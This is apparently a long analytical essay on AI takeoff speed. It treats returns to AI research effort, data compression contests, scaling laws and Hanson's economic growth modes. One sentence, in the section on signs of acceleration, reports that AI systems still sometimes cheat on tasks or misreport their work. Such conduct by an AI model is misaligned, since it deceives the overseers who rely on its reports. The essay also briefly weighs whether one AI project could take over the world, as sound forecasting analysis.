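Even in that case, full automation could bring a large speed-up at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day with its computing power. If an AI system uses 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers. They think anything from 2 million to 200 million is plausible. Leading AI companies employ thousands. In the table above, a thousandfold increase in researchers still raises research effort tenfold under the middle assumption.

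The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert ability will cost about as much to run as today's. Forethought notes that the first ones might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's work, so ten million copies would accomplish only as much as a few thousand people. Efficiency improvements would then expand this workforce from a much lower starting point.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1, even though it slows over time. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes roughly 30 times as good in a little under a year.

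Chan and colleagues do not present their calculation as a prediction, and they acknowledge that growing computing power may have inflated the historical r. Generation time could also be a problem if long training runs delay each round of the loop. However, developers can improve a model repeatedly after pretraining without starting again.

They also see reasons why r could be higher. Most estimates leave out post-training and the software that lets models use tools. A more capable AI system may also contribute something that greater numbers cannot, because even a huge group of mediocre researchers might not replace one brilliant one. Finally, economists have tested the research equation on workforces that grew by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds when a workforce grows a thousandfold.

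### Tasks that AI cannot do

AI may take over some kinds of research work long before others. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides its budget between people and machines. Every task is necessary, so faster work on one can only partly compensate for slow work on another. In this model, a 1% improvement in the machines speeds up research by 1% multiplied by their share of the budget, or 0.5% if machines account for half the spending.

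That share falls as the machines improve, because the laboratory gets the same work from them for less money and spends more on people to do the other tasks. Suppose machines can do half the tasks, initially at the same cost as people, and bottlenecks are moderately strong (θ = −1 in Jones's notation). Making the machines a hundred times as cost-effective speeds up research 3.3-fold, and their share of spending drops from 50% to 9%. Even perfect machines would speed up research only fourfold. The returns to intelligence shrink because intelligence is no longer the scarce input, even though the machines remain as useful as ever at their own tasks.

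The limit rises as AI learns to do more tasks. Tadepalli builds this into a model of the feedback loop by separating capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. He makes the distinction because the usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

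In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions both hold:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here η (eta) measures how quickly efficiency rises as AI technology advances, μ (mu) measures how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, and σ (sigma) measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. The first ratio is the ordinary r, applied to inference efficiency, and the second is its equivalent for capability.

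Progress in efficiency and progress in capability cannot replace each other, so the smaller ratio determines whether the loop accelerates. If only efficiency rises, the tasks still left to humans hold research back, as in Jones's laboratory. AI that becomes more capable without becoming more efficient can do more tasks, but it has to spread the same computing power across all of them.

Tadepalli estimates the first ratio by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff, which gives 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements. The most heavily weighted measurement, based on the falling price of running models, would give a ratio of 1.36 by itself. The lowest, the factor of 2.6 over eleven years from Gundlach and colleagues, would give about 0.1.

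The second ratio requires a measure of how much research AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then uses METR's tasks to estimate how much work is in tasks longer than any given length, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting ratio is 3.45.

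Capability therefore seems to be growing fast enough, while efficiency is very close to the threshold. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence, with these results:

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and his model doesn't include a limit on experiments, which the other researchers disagree about. The estimate for capability also depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When he included all tasks longer than one hour, very long tasks made up much more of the work, which would lower the second ratio to about 1.4.

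According to the model, researchers most need to measure the growth rate of efficiency. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a simulation accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Signs of acceleration so far

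AI companies already use their own systems for research, so part of the loop is running. According to figures collected by Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% early that year. OpenAI and Google report using AI in almost all technical work, though Google says the extent varies by task.

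These figures describe who does the work, but a company can automate most of its coding without progressing much faster. As a rough estimate from Jones's model, perfect machines for 26% of the tasks would speed up research by at most 83% if bottlenecks were as strong as in the earlier example. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories but published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check its calculation.

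Direct evidence that progress has sped up is more limited. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024, but by Tadepalli's figures, more than half of its recent growth came from additional computing power. OpenAI's combined staff and computing power were also growing several-fold a year, so faster progress alone would not show that AI had begun to sustain its own improvement.

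In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop was still too weak for this. Chan and colleagues, writing in September, think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They also list weaknesses that could hold such systems back. AI still sometimes cheats on tasks or misreports its work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

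### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and should now run experiments. One experiment would measure how much of software progress comes from better data by training old and new algorithms on the same text, then changing only the text. If most of the gains came from data, they would consider a software explosion less likely. Epoch AI allows that AI could instead drive progress by building better training exercises for itself.

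They would also randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how many useful improvements each group found. If one group got a tenth of the usual amount, its research effort should fall by almost 80% under the formula behind Ho and Whitfill's correction, or by about 70% with the elasticity of 2.58 from Whitfill and Wu's first model. A small trial could easily miss that difference. Giving some groups many more AI researchers but the same computing power would separate the theories much more clearly, as the thousandfold example shows.

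A further experiment would test whether improvements that worked in small models also work in progressively larger ones. If most did, AI researchers could make discoveries with little computing power, and the shortage of chips would matter less. Testing the improvements at the largest scale would require as much computing power as training a leading model, and only a few companies have that much.

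## Data compression

Programmers have competed since 1996 to store the same files in fewer bytes, so data compression has a longer record than AI training. In 2014 Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, argued that this record was the best historical evidence about takeoff. Compression gains had shrunk from 20% over seven years to less than 2% over four, so he thought forecasters should not expect anything close to increasing returns.

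### Prediction and file size

The best text compressors work by prediction. Before each character, the program assigns a probability to every character that could come next. It can then store the actual character in about −log2 p bits, where p is the probability it assigned to that character. A character with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three, so better predictions produce a smaller file. The decompressor runs the same predictor on the text it has already restored, so it gets the same probabilities and can decode the next character.

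Take the string ABABABAC, from an alphabet of the four letters A to D.

| Predictor | Cost in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all four letters as equally likely | 8 × 2 | 16 |
| Uses each letter's frequency (A 1/2, B 3/8, C 1/8) | 4 × 1 + 3 × 1.42 + 3 | 11.2 |
| After the first letter, gives 7/8 to A and B alternating | 2 + 6 × 0.19 + 4.6 | 7.7 |

The third predictor needs many bits to encode the final C, because it had assigned a probability of only 1/24 to each unexpected letter. It still compresses the text much better than the others. But the rule about alternation takes up space in the program, and compression contests count the program's size as well as the compressed file's. Otherwise a contestant could store the whole text inside the decompressor.

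The AI researcher Marcus Hutter funds the best-known compression contest, the Hutter Prize. On its web page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, he argues that intelligence is hard to define but file sizes can be measured exactly. To compress data, a program has to find regularities in it, which is also much of what scientists do. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, traces the contest to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours explanations a short program can express, and to AIXI, Hutter's extension of it to an agent that chooses actions.

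The computer scientist Matt Mahoney runs the other two contests discussed here. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), he argues that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. A program that could calculate the true probability of every reply in a conversation could choose its own replies as people do. Even ordinary prediction requires some knowledge of the world. For example, "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound alike, so a speech recogniser has to assign a much higher probability to the first.

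Eric Baum, another AI researcher, considers compact representations of the world an important part of intelligence. McCluskey notes that Baum expects a slow takeoff, while the physicist Max Tegmark, who likes to define science as data compression, has suggested one lasting "hours or seconds". Linking compression to intelligence evidently doesn't commit anyone to a particular takeoff speed.

### Three contests

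The oldest contest uses the Calgary Corpus, a set of 14 files that includes two books, some academic papers, program code and a picture. Leonid Broukhis ran it with prize money for twenty years, and Mahoney has run it without prizes since 2016. The Hutter Prize began in 2006 with 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and moved to a gigabyte in 2020. The third contest, run by Mahoney, ranks programs on the same gigabyte but does not limit hardware.

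| Contest | Data | Limits on each program |
|---|---|---|
| Calgary challenge, current rules | 3.1 megabytes | 6 hours, 4 GB of memory |
| Hutter Prize, current rules | 1 gigabyte | About 50 hours, 10 GB of memory, no graphics chips |
| Large Text Compression Benchmark | The same gigabyte | None |

The first two contests have produced the following records, of which the Calgary entries are a selection.

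| Contest | Date | Size in bytes | Bits per character | Saving on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary | September 1997 | 759,881 | 1.94 | – |
| Calgary | August 2001 | 692,154 | 1.76 | 8.9% |
| Calgary | December 2004 | 608,980 | 1.55 | 12.0% |
| Calgary | May 2006 | 589,863 | 1.50 | 3.1% |
| Calgary | July 2010 | 580,170 | 1.48 | 1.6% |
| Hutter, 100 megabytes | March 2006 (baseline) | 18,324,887 | 1.47 | – |
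| Hutter, 100 megabytes | September 2006 | 17,073,018 | 1.37 | 6.8% |
| Hutter, 100 megabytes | May 2007 | 16,481,655 | 1.32 | 3.5% |
| Hutter, 100 megabytes | May 2009 | 15,949,688 | 1.28 | 3.2% |
| Hutter, 100 megabytes | November 2017 | 15,284,944 | 1.22 | 4.2% |
| Hutter, 1 gigabyte | July 2019 (baseline) | 116,673,681 | 0.93 | – |
| Hutter, 1 gigabyte | May 2021 | 115,352,938 | 0.92 | 1.1% |
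| Hutter, 1 gigabyte | July 2023 | 114,156,155 | 0.91 | 1.0% |
| Hutter, 1 gigabyte | February 2024 | 112,578,322 | 0.90 | 1.4% |
| Hutter, 1 gigabyte | September 2024 | 110,793,128 | 0.89 | 1.6% |

Longer files usually need fewer bits per character because the program learns as it reads, so bits per character aren't comparable between contests that use files of different lengths. The Hutter Prize pays only for improvements of at least 1%, so smaller gains never reach the list of winners, and the size of each listed improvement is weak evidence about whether progress is slowing. The time between awards is more informative. The first two awards for the gigabyte file came roughly two years apart, and the next two came at intervals of about seven months.

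At the end of April 2026, the latest winner listed was still fx2-cmix, the September 2024 program. *cmix-obias*, a submission descended from it, shows how contestants work within the time limit. Fifteen optimisations made the code 76% faster, and its developer used the saved running time for a larger neural component.

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which has no hardware limits, has received newer entries, but none from 2025 or 2026 had taken first place as of its March 2026 update.

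| Program | Date released or listed | Size in bytes | Time to compress | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nncp v3.2 (first) | October 2023 | 107,261,318 | 67 hours | 7.6 GB |
| cmix v21 (second) | September 2024 | 108,244,767 | 173 hours | 31 GB |
| jax-compress (fourth) | March 2026 | 113,393,442 | 31 hours | 42 GB |
| glza 0.12 (29th) | March 2026 | 161,678,356 | 3.3 hours | 15 GB |
| kanzi (31st) | April 2025 | 162,088,350 | 8 minutes | 3.1 GB |

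fx2-cmix is third, at 110,351,665 bytes. Its prize entry is larger because the prize total also includes the 441,463 bytes of the compressor (Bowery, 2024, *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*). Some newer entries are designed more for speed than for size. Kanzi takes minutes, compared with a week for cmix, and glza decompresses the whole gigabyte in about nine seconds.

### McCluskey's inference

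McCluskey compared several precedents to avoid relying on one favourite. He asked whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones, and whether each unit of effort yields less as a field advances. He thought compression offered the best combination of similarity to general AI and well-measured data. It pointed to strongly diminishing returns, and weakly suggested that big and small insights both contributed. He ranked the Flynn effect second, and considered chess programs, solvers and other software less informative.

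His figures are right. The Calgary record fell by 19.9% between September 1997 and December 2004, and by 1.6% between the last two entries. But progress sped up before it almost stopped. The compressed file shrank by 8.9% in the four years to August 2001, by 14.2% in the next four and a third years, and by only 2.3% in the four and a half years after that. The case for diminishing returns therefore depends mostly on the last of these periods.

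Alexander Rhatushnyak set half of the twelve Calgary records, including the one in May 2006. Three months later he started submitting programs to the new Hutter Prize, and he won its first three awards by May 2009. While the Calgary record fell by 1.6%, the 100-megabyte Wikipedia record fell by 13%. The new file probably offered easier gains, since nobody had yet tuned a program to it. Even so, Calgary progress may have slowed more because Rhatushnyak was spending his time elsewhere than because compression had become harder.

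Nobody recorded how much time anyone spent, so the record cannot show whether returns to research effort were rising or falling. McCluskey thought the brainpower going into software had probably grown exponentially, so he took exponential progress in a typical field to mean that returns were neither clearly increasing nor clearly decreasing. He had no such growth figure for compression, where the effort was tiny and could change suddenly. The Hutter Prize's eight awards total about €38,000 over eighteen years. *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, a post on the prize's forum, mentions a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries, which would not show up in the table of records unless one of those entries won.

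McCluskey thought the difference between the software record and the record of biological intelligence suggested a one-time shift to faster growth when software reached human level, so he did not conclude that takeoff would be slow throughout. He also measured speed in the subjective time of the fastest minds, so a takeoff that seemed gradual to them could still look sudden to people.

### Hanson's many tools

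Robin Hanson shared McCluskey's doubts about an explosion and gave a reason why gains might be hard to achieve. In *Irreducible Detail*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the world is full of detail that no simple theory can easily predict. Thermodynamics makes precise information about a system hard to obtain. Breaking a good code takes specific knowledge of that code. Easy ways to forecast asset prices must be rare, because anyone who had one could earn so much from it.

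Hanson thinks intelligence is similar. Human brains are clever mainly because they contain many powerful tools, each useful for only some things, and good software is built the same way. Most ways to improve a tool or find a new one cost more than they would earn. If so, there may be no general theory of intelligence that would give the first project to find it an overwhelming lead. In a note added to the essay, Hanson recommends McCluskey's commentary, but he doesn't discuss the compression contests.

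They offer a small test of his view. Cmix, the runner-up in Mahoney's ranking, is a collection of tools that combines predictions from many separate models. Its first version improved on earlier programs partly by adding more models. Nncp, the leader, relies mainly on one transformer, which learns to predict the file as it reads. A general learning method beat specialised models accumulated over decades, but by only 0.9%, and it needed a graphics card, which the Hutter Prize's rules forbid.

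On a gigabyte of text, Hanson's many tools and the single learner perform almost equally well. The transformer's larger advantage appears with far more data and computing power than either contest allows. Hanson could answer that a big transformer develops many specialised tools internally. That may be true, but his argument about cost depends on someone paying to invent each tool separately, and nobody had to do that for the transformer's tools.

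### The entropy floor

The entropy floor is the smallest average size to which any compressor can reduce data from a given source. English text has one because a writer can usually continue a sentence in several reasonable ways, and even a perfect predictor can't know which one the writer will choose.

Suppose the floor is 0.8 bits per character, and each new program removes half of the avoidable error, meaning the cost above the floor.

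| Bits per character | Reduction in file size | Reduction in avoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.9 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.9 to 0.85 | 5.6% | 50% |
| 0.85 to 0.825 | 2.9% | 50% |
| 0.825 to 0.8125 | 1.5% | 50% |

The reductions in file size would shrink sharply, much as they did in the Calgary contest, even though the predictor improved by the same proportion each time. As files approach their minimum size, these gains must shrink whatever the returns to intelligence, even if each step takes half as much work as the last.

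It is hard to determine how far text can be compressed. In the mid-twentieth century Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess successive characters of a text and estimated that English contains about one bit per character. This estimate is very uncertain because different sets of probabilities can lead to the same guesses. In the forum thread *I wrote a program to filter out the junk*, Mahoney used simulations of Shannon's game to put the figure between 0.9 and 1.1 bits, but called this speculative. The best programs already compress the Wikipedia gigabyte to 0.86 bits per character, but that file also contains formatting code, which is easier to predict than prose.

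The limit on compressing a fixed file is the length of the shortest program that could produce it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Awarded for Even Smaller Data Compression Milestone* points out that each record brings the contest closer to this unknown minimum. The Calgary files may have been close to their minimum at 1.48 bits per character, even though that is well above the usual estimates for English. Three megabytes are too few to learn much English from, and any knowledge the programmer builds in takes up space.

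The significance of the recent records therefore depends on where the floor is, which nobody knows. Between 2019 and 2024, the Hutter Prize record for the gigabyte file fell by 5%. That removed about 35% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.8 bits per character, but only 14% if it is 0.6. The floor weakens McCluskey's inference but doesn't support the opposite one, since it could be used to excuse any disappointing result.

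File size is also a different quantity from the one in the research equation, where A can stand for efficiency. Version 3 of nncp came out in April 2021, eleven weeks after version 2.1, and produced a file only 1.9% smaller. But it finished in less than a third of the time on the same hardware, so its efficiency more than tripled.

### Language models as compressors

Language models are trained to reduce the same −log p that determines file size, so any of them can serve as a compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) tested this with DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, which compressed the Wikipedia gigabyte to 8.3% of its size, or about 0.66 bits per character. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also compressed patches of photographs to 43% of their size, versus 59% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16%, versus 30%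 for the audio format FLAC.

The Wikipedia result doesn't count the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so under the contests' rules the "compressed" file would be about 140 times as large as the original. The 0.66 figure also isn't an estimate of the floor, because Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia and the model may have memorized parts of it.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that this rule has cut the prize off from the methods that made AI succeed. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text makes up for its extra size only after compressing about 800 terabytes. According to the essay, the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years. The rules also let contestants tune a program to this one file. Several recent entries gained by reordering the file's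 articles before compressing them, a clever technique that would do little to help a system understand something new.

The essay proposes a contest to predict future edits to Wikipedia instead. Nobody could memorise the answers, so the contest would not need to count a model's size against its score. Each entrant would receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them. Prediction error would still have a floor, but the contest would measure new predictive ability much more directly.

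Large models already provide a better record of how prediction improves with resources. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this equation to their loss, the average value of −log p for each token:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the equation gives a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is avoidable. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take about a hundred times the computation. It would halve the avoidable loss but reduce the total by only 6%, to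 1.81.

The equation gives some support to both sides. Each step looks much larger when measured from the floor, as McCluskey's critics would expect. But halving the avoidable loss still takes around a hundred times the computation, and halving it again would multiply the computation by more than another hundred. Returns to computing power therefore diminish even after the floor is subtracted. Returns to research are a separate matter, because better methods reduce the computation needed for each step.

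The irreducible term is estimated by extrapolation. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the data, refitted the equation and got 1.82 instead of 1.69. By their estimate, Chinchilla's avoidable loss was only about 0.16.

### From better prediction to greater ability

Even if we could measure avoidable error exactly, we still wouldn't know how much each reduction matters. Suppose a book of a million characters compresses to a million bits and contains a hundred multiplication problems with three-digit answers. A predictor that can't multiply has to guess among about a thousand possibilities, so each answer takes about ten bits to encode. Learning to multiply would save about a thousand bits, so the predictor would gain an entirely new ability while the file shrank by only 0.1%.

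Small advantages in prediction can also add up. A record of fair coin tosses can't be compressed below an average of one bit per toss. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, a predictor who knows this can shrink the record by only 0.03%. But over 10,000 equal bets at even odds, the same knowledge gives about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. Hanson is probably right that most details of markets and innovations will stay unpredictable, but an AI system would need to be only slightly better than its competitors at predicting the rest to profit.

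Results from experiments with language models are more mixed. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about thirty models on twelve tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. It also measured how well each model compressed text from the same fields, using recent text to limit the advantage of memorised passages. Models that used fewer bits per character tended to have higher average test scores. The relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of around −0.95.

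A linear relationship between compression and test scores would support McCluskey's argument. If each additional bit saved adds the same number of points, and bits become harder to save, then points become harder to gain too. But test scores have a ceiling, and their units are arbitrary, like those of the ratings and percentages in Thorstad's argument. The models also differed in many ways besides compression, so the correlation cannot show that better prediction alone raised the scores.

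Individual abilities can appear more suddenly than an average suggests. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tracked models of several sizes during training. On some tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, and then rose. That value was about the same for models of different sizes. A small improvement in prediction could therefore leave an ability almost unchanged or start its rise, depending on the model's loss beforehand.

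It is difficult to forecast how performance on particular tasks will change as models grow. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed earlier data on these changes and found that only 39% of cases closely followed a simple predictable trend.

Long tasks are the strongest reason to expect small gains to matter. If a system completes each step correctly with probability p and cannot repair its mistakes, it has an even chance of finishing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets the system finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models the plan and the facts they needed, so that the only difficulty was carrying out many simple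 steps. Larger models completed many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step.

The experiment also showed that the formula is too simple, because p did not stay constant. Models became more likely to make mistakes when the conversation already contained some of their earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason before answering largely did. That training rewards correct answers, which may not help a model predict ordinary text, so the improvement could be completely absent from a compression record.

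## What the cases share and where they differ

Comparing all seven cases shows that their records measure different things. This accounts for much of the apparent conflict between computer chips, which seem to point towards a fast takeoff, and data compression, which seems to point towards a slow one.

| Case | Input measured | Output measured | Did the output feed back into the input? | What people say it shows | Weakest step |
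|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Years and generations of selection | Skull volume | Possibly, if clever rivals strengthened selection for cleverness | Cognitive gains did not become exponentially harder | From skull volume to ability |
| Language and culture | Population size and time | Toolkits, test scores | Yes, through teaching, books and tools | Much of the human lead was a one-time gain | Dividing credit between brains and culture |
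| Evolution as a search | Estimated computation in animal brains | Human intelligence, reached once | Hardly | An upper limit on the search engineers need | From reaching human level to the speed beyond it |
| Moore's law | Research spending | Transistor density | Slightly, through design software | AI chip designers would accelerate progress | From faster thinking to faster factories |
| Chess and solvers | Tests, authors, computing power | Ratings, solving speed | Hardly | Software improves about as fast as hardware | From one testable skill to general ability |
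| AI training | Papers, staff, computing power | Computation needed for a given performance | Recently, through AI-written code | Returns are close to the threshold for acceleration | Separating researchers from computing power |
| Data compression | Calendar time | File size | No | Returns fade quickly | From file size to ability |

Only the records for chips, classical software and AI training include research effort, so r, the returns to research effort, can be estimated only for these three. Before any correction for a shortage of computing power, the central estimates range from 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish to about 5 for chips. In the other four cases the input is time, population or a rough count of computation, so a slowdown could mean either that progress had become harder or that less effort was going into it.

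Culture is the clearest example of a long-running feedback loop, but nobody can calculate a return from its record, which consists of things like fish hooks and test scores. The chip industry kept far better figures, but its feedback was weak. AI training may become the first case to combine strong feedback with good measurements.

Some of the cases can be combined, because the output of one is the input to another. Each doubling of research effort on chips went with about five doublings of transistor density. Thompson and colleagues estimate that chess programs gained about 73 rating points for each doubling of computing power. If density is a proxy for computing power, a doubling of chip research went with a gain of about 365 points, which would make the new program roughly an eight-to-one favourite over the old one. The returns to chip research look less extraordinary when measured in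 games won than in transistor density. The 365-point figure is rough, because chess software improved at the same time as the hardware.

Yudkowsky objects to counting how many precedents are exponential and how many are flat, as if each case, including AI, were a random draw from the same set of curves. A forecast should instead depend on which causes of those curves are also present in AI research.

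### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson prefers to start from a class of similar past events, and he chose the great speed-ups in economic growth. This class produces one of the most dramatic forecasts in the debate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he divided history into long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, with rare transitions to a much faster mode.

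Hanson's data are 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he was the first to study economic output over such a long period, where earlier researchers had used population. For most of that period, however, the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred output from population by assuming that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates, about ten thousand people at two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. About four million people were alive when farming began, so the population had doubled between eight and nine times in two million years, or about once every 230,000 years.

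He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The largest animal's mass doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million, so the largest brains doubled about every 34 million years. He admitted that brain size does not translate directly into economic output.

Hanson then fitted three exponential curves to the output data, with an additional number for each transition that let it be sudden or gradual.

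| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150-fold | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 145-fold | 2.3 weeks |

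The last column is the forecast. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and another 145-fold speed-up would cut it to 2.3 weeks. An economy growing at that pace would become almost seven million times larger in a year.

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting doublings of output. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6. If industry had lasted for as many as either, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996, but industry had already produced more than nine doublings by 2000. The era of brain growth lasted for 16 doublings, which would put the next transition in 2072.

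In a 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson gave the new doubling time as a week to a month and expected the change to take a few years at most. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his popular article in IEEE Spectrum, repeats that range but starts from a doubling time of 15 years and a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times, which give about three weeks to three months. The range of a week to a month fits better with the 6.3 years in his earlier paper.

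In his model, the world economy doubles every 6.3 years once a long transition is over, but the real economy has never grown that fast. In 2020, when the industrial curve overtakes the farming one, the model's growth rate is the average of the two curves' rates, a doubling about every 12.5 years. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that also uses De Long's estimates, puts the most recent doubling at more than 20 years. The forecast of a doubling time of a few weeks therefore extrapolates from a rate that was itself an extrapolation, and growth so far has been slower than the model implies.

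Hanson also tried a sum of four exponential curves. It fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but needed an odd extra mode with a 58-year doubling time. Its forecasts for the next doubling time are about 18 days, five weeks, one year and four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but would leave people far more time to respond than one that doubles every 18 days.

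Hanson tested both models using only the data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the version he prefers predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version's estimate of the industrial doubling time was almost the same as with the full data, so he trusts its growth rates more than its dates. But the four-curve version, which forecast the twentieth century better, allows a much slower next growth mode.

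With so few transitions, the choice of which ones to count matters too. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objects that human history contains only two, and doubts that two events reveal a law. Ege Erdil replies that such ignorance is no reason to expect present growth to last either, and that any forecast needs some model. A commenter on *The weak inside view* objects instead that a closer look would reveal many more than four transitions, such as the evolution of multicellular life.

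Hanson also argues that early adopters gained less with each new mode, partly because people became better at sharing information and more dependent on each other. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expects only moderate inequality from the next transition and thinks it very unlikely that a single AI project in a basement would take over the world. This forecast rests on the same few transitions as his estimate of the doubling time, although there is other evidence for the trend towards sharing information.

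### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Hanson's work on growth modes uses the outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo contrasted this with the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case at hand. Hanson warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, like those investors made when they decided that the old rules did not apply to internet companies.

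Yudkowsky answers with an argument that Robert Lucas made about inflation in 1976. While the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to keep inflation moderate, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. When the Fed stopped trying to keep inflation moderate so that it could push unemployment lower still, employers and workers began to expect inflation and adjusted to it, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model how people make decisions, because patterns in aggregate data may not hold when policy changes.

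By the same reasoning, a trend produced by human researchers may not continue after they are replaced. For example, Yudkowsky would model chess progress as a function of computing power and the time engineers spend on the program, and ask what happens if the engineers become faster or cleverer.

Economists have since supplied part of what he asked for. The research equation is a model of this kind, and Erdil and colleagues fitted it to the Stockfish record. But Lucas's argument also applies to this equation. The value of λ could change if AI systems did the research, because identical copies of one system might duplicate far more of each other's work than people do, or far less if they coordinate well.

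Hanson replies that anyone can invent a mechanism. There are endless ways to divide up the world, and most of them explain nothing, so he wants new concepts tested on familiar problems first. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote in a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes. He found Yudkowsky's ideas about returns on larger or better-designed minds too speculative to build on because nobody had tested them.

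Hanson has his own causal explanation, though, based on ems, his term for software emulations of scanned human brains. He gives three reasons why machines that could do most human mental work would speed up growth. A factory can make a machine worker faster than parents and schools can raise a person. The cost of such workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. And computers would improve faster as their use grew.

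Yudkowsky thinks this leaves out the most important effects. Companies cannot hire a researcher with three times the normal brain volume, so they hire more researchers, but an AI company could choose between more minds, faster ones, larger ones and better-designed ones. He expects the last three to be worth more, since no number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of a human. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model does not mean he considers it negligible, and that every model leaves out important things. Yudkowsky accepted this but argued that every effect missing here would raise the forecast, so the forecast would be predictably too low.

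Yudkowsky also asks how anyone should choose which class of past events to compare AI with. Hanson groups AI with farming and industry, while Ray Kurzweil groups it with Moore's law. Someone in an online discussion grouped it with prophecies of a new world, whose success rate is 0%, and accused everyone else of taking the inside view. Yudkowsky says that two people who disagree about causes can look for evidence that distinguishes their theories, but he doesn't know what to do when each simply presents a different list of precedents.

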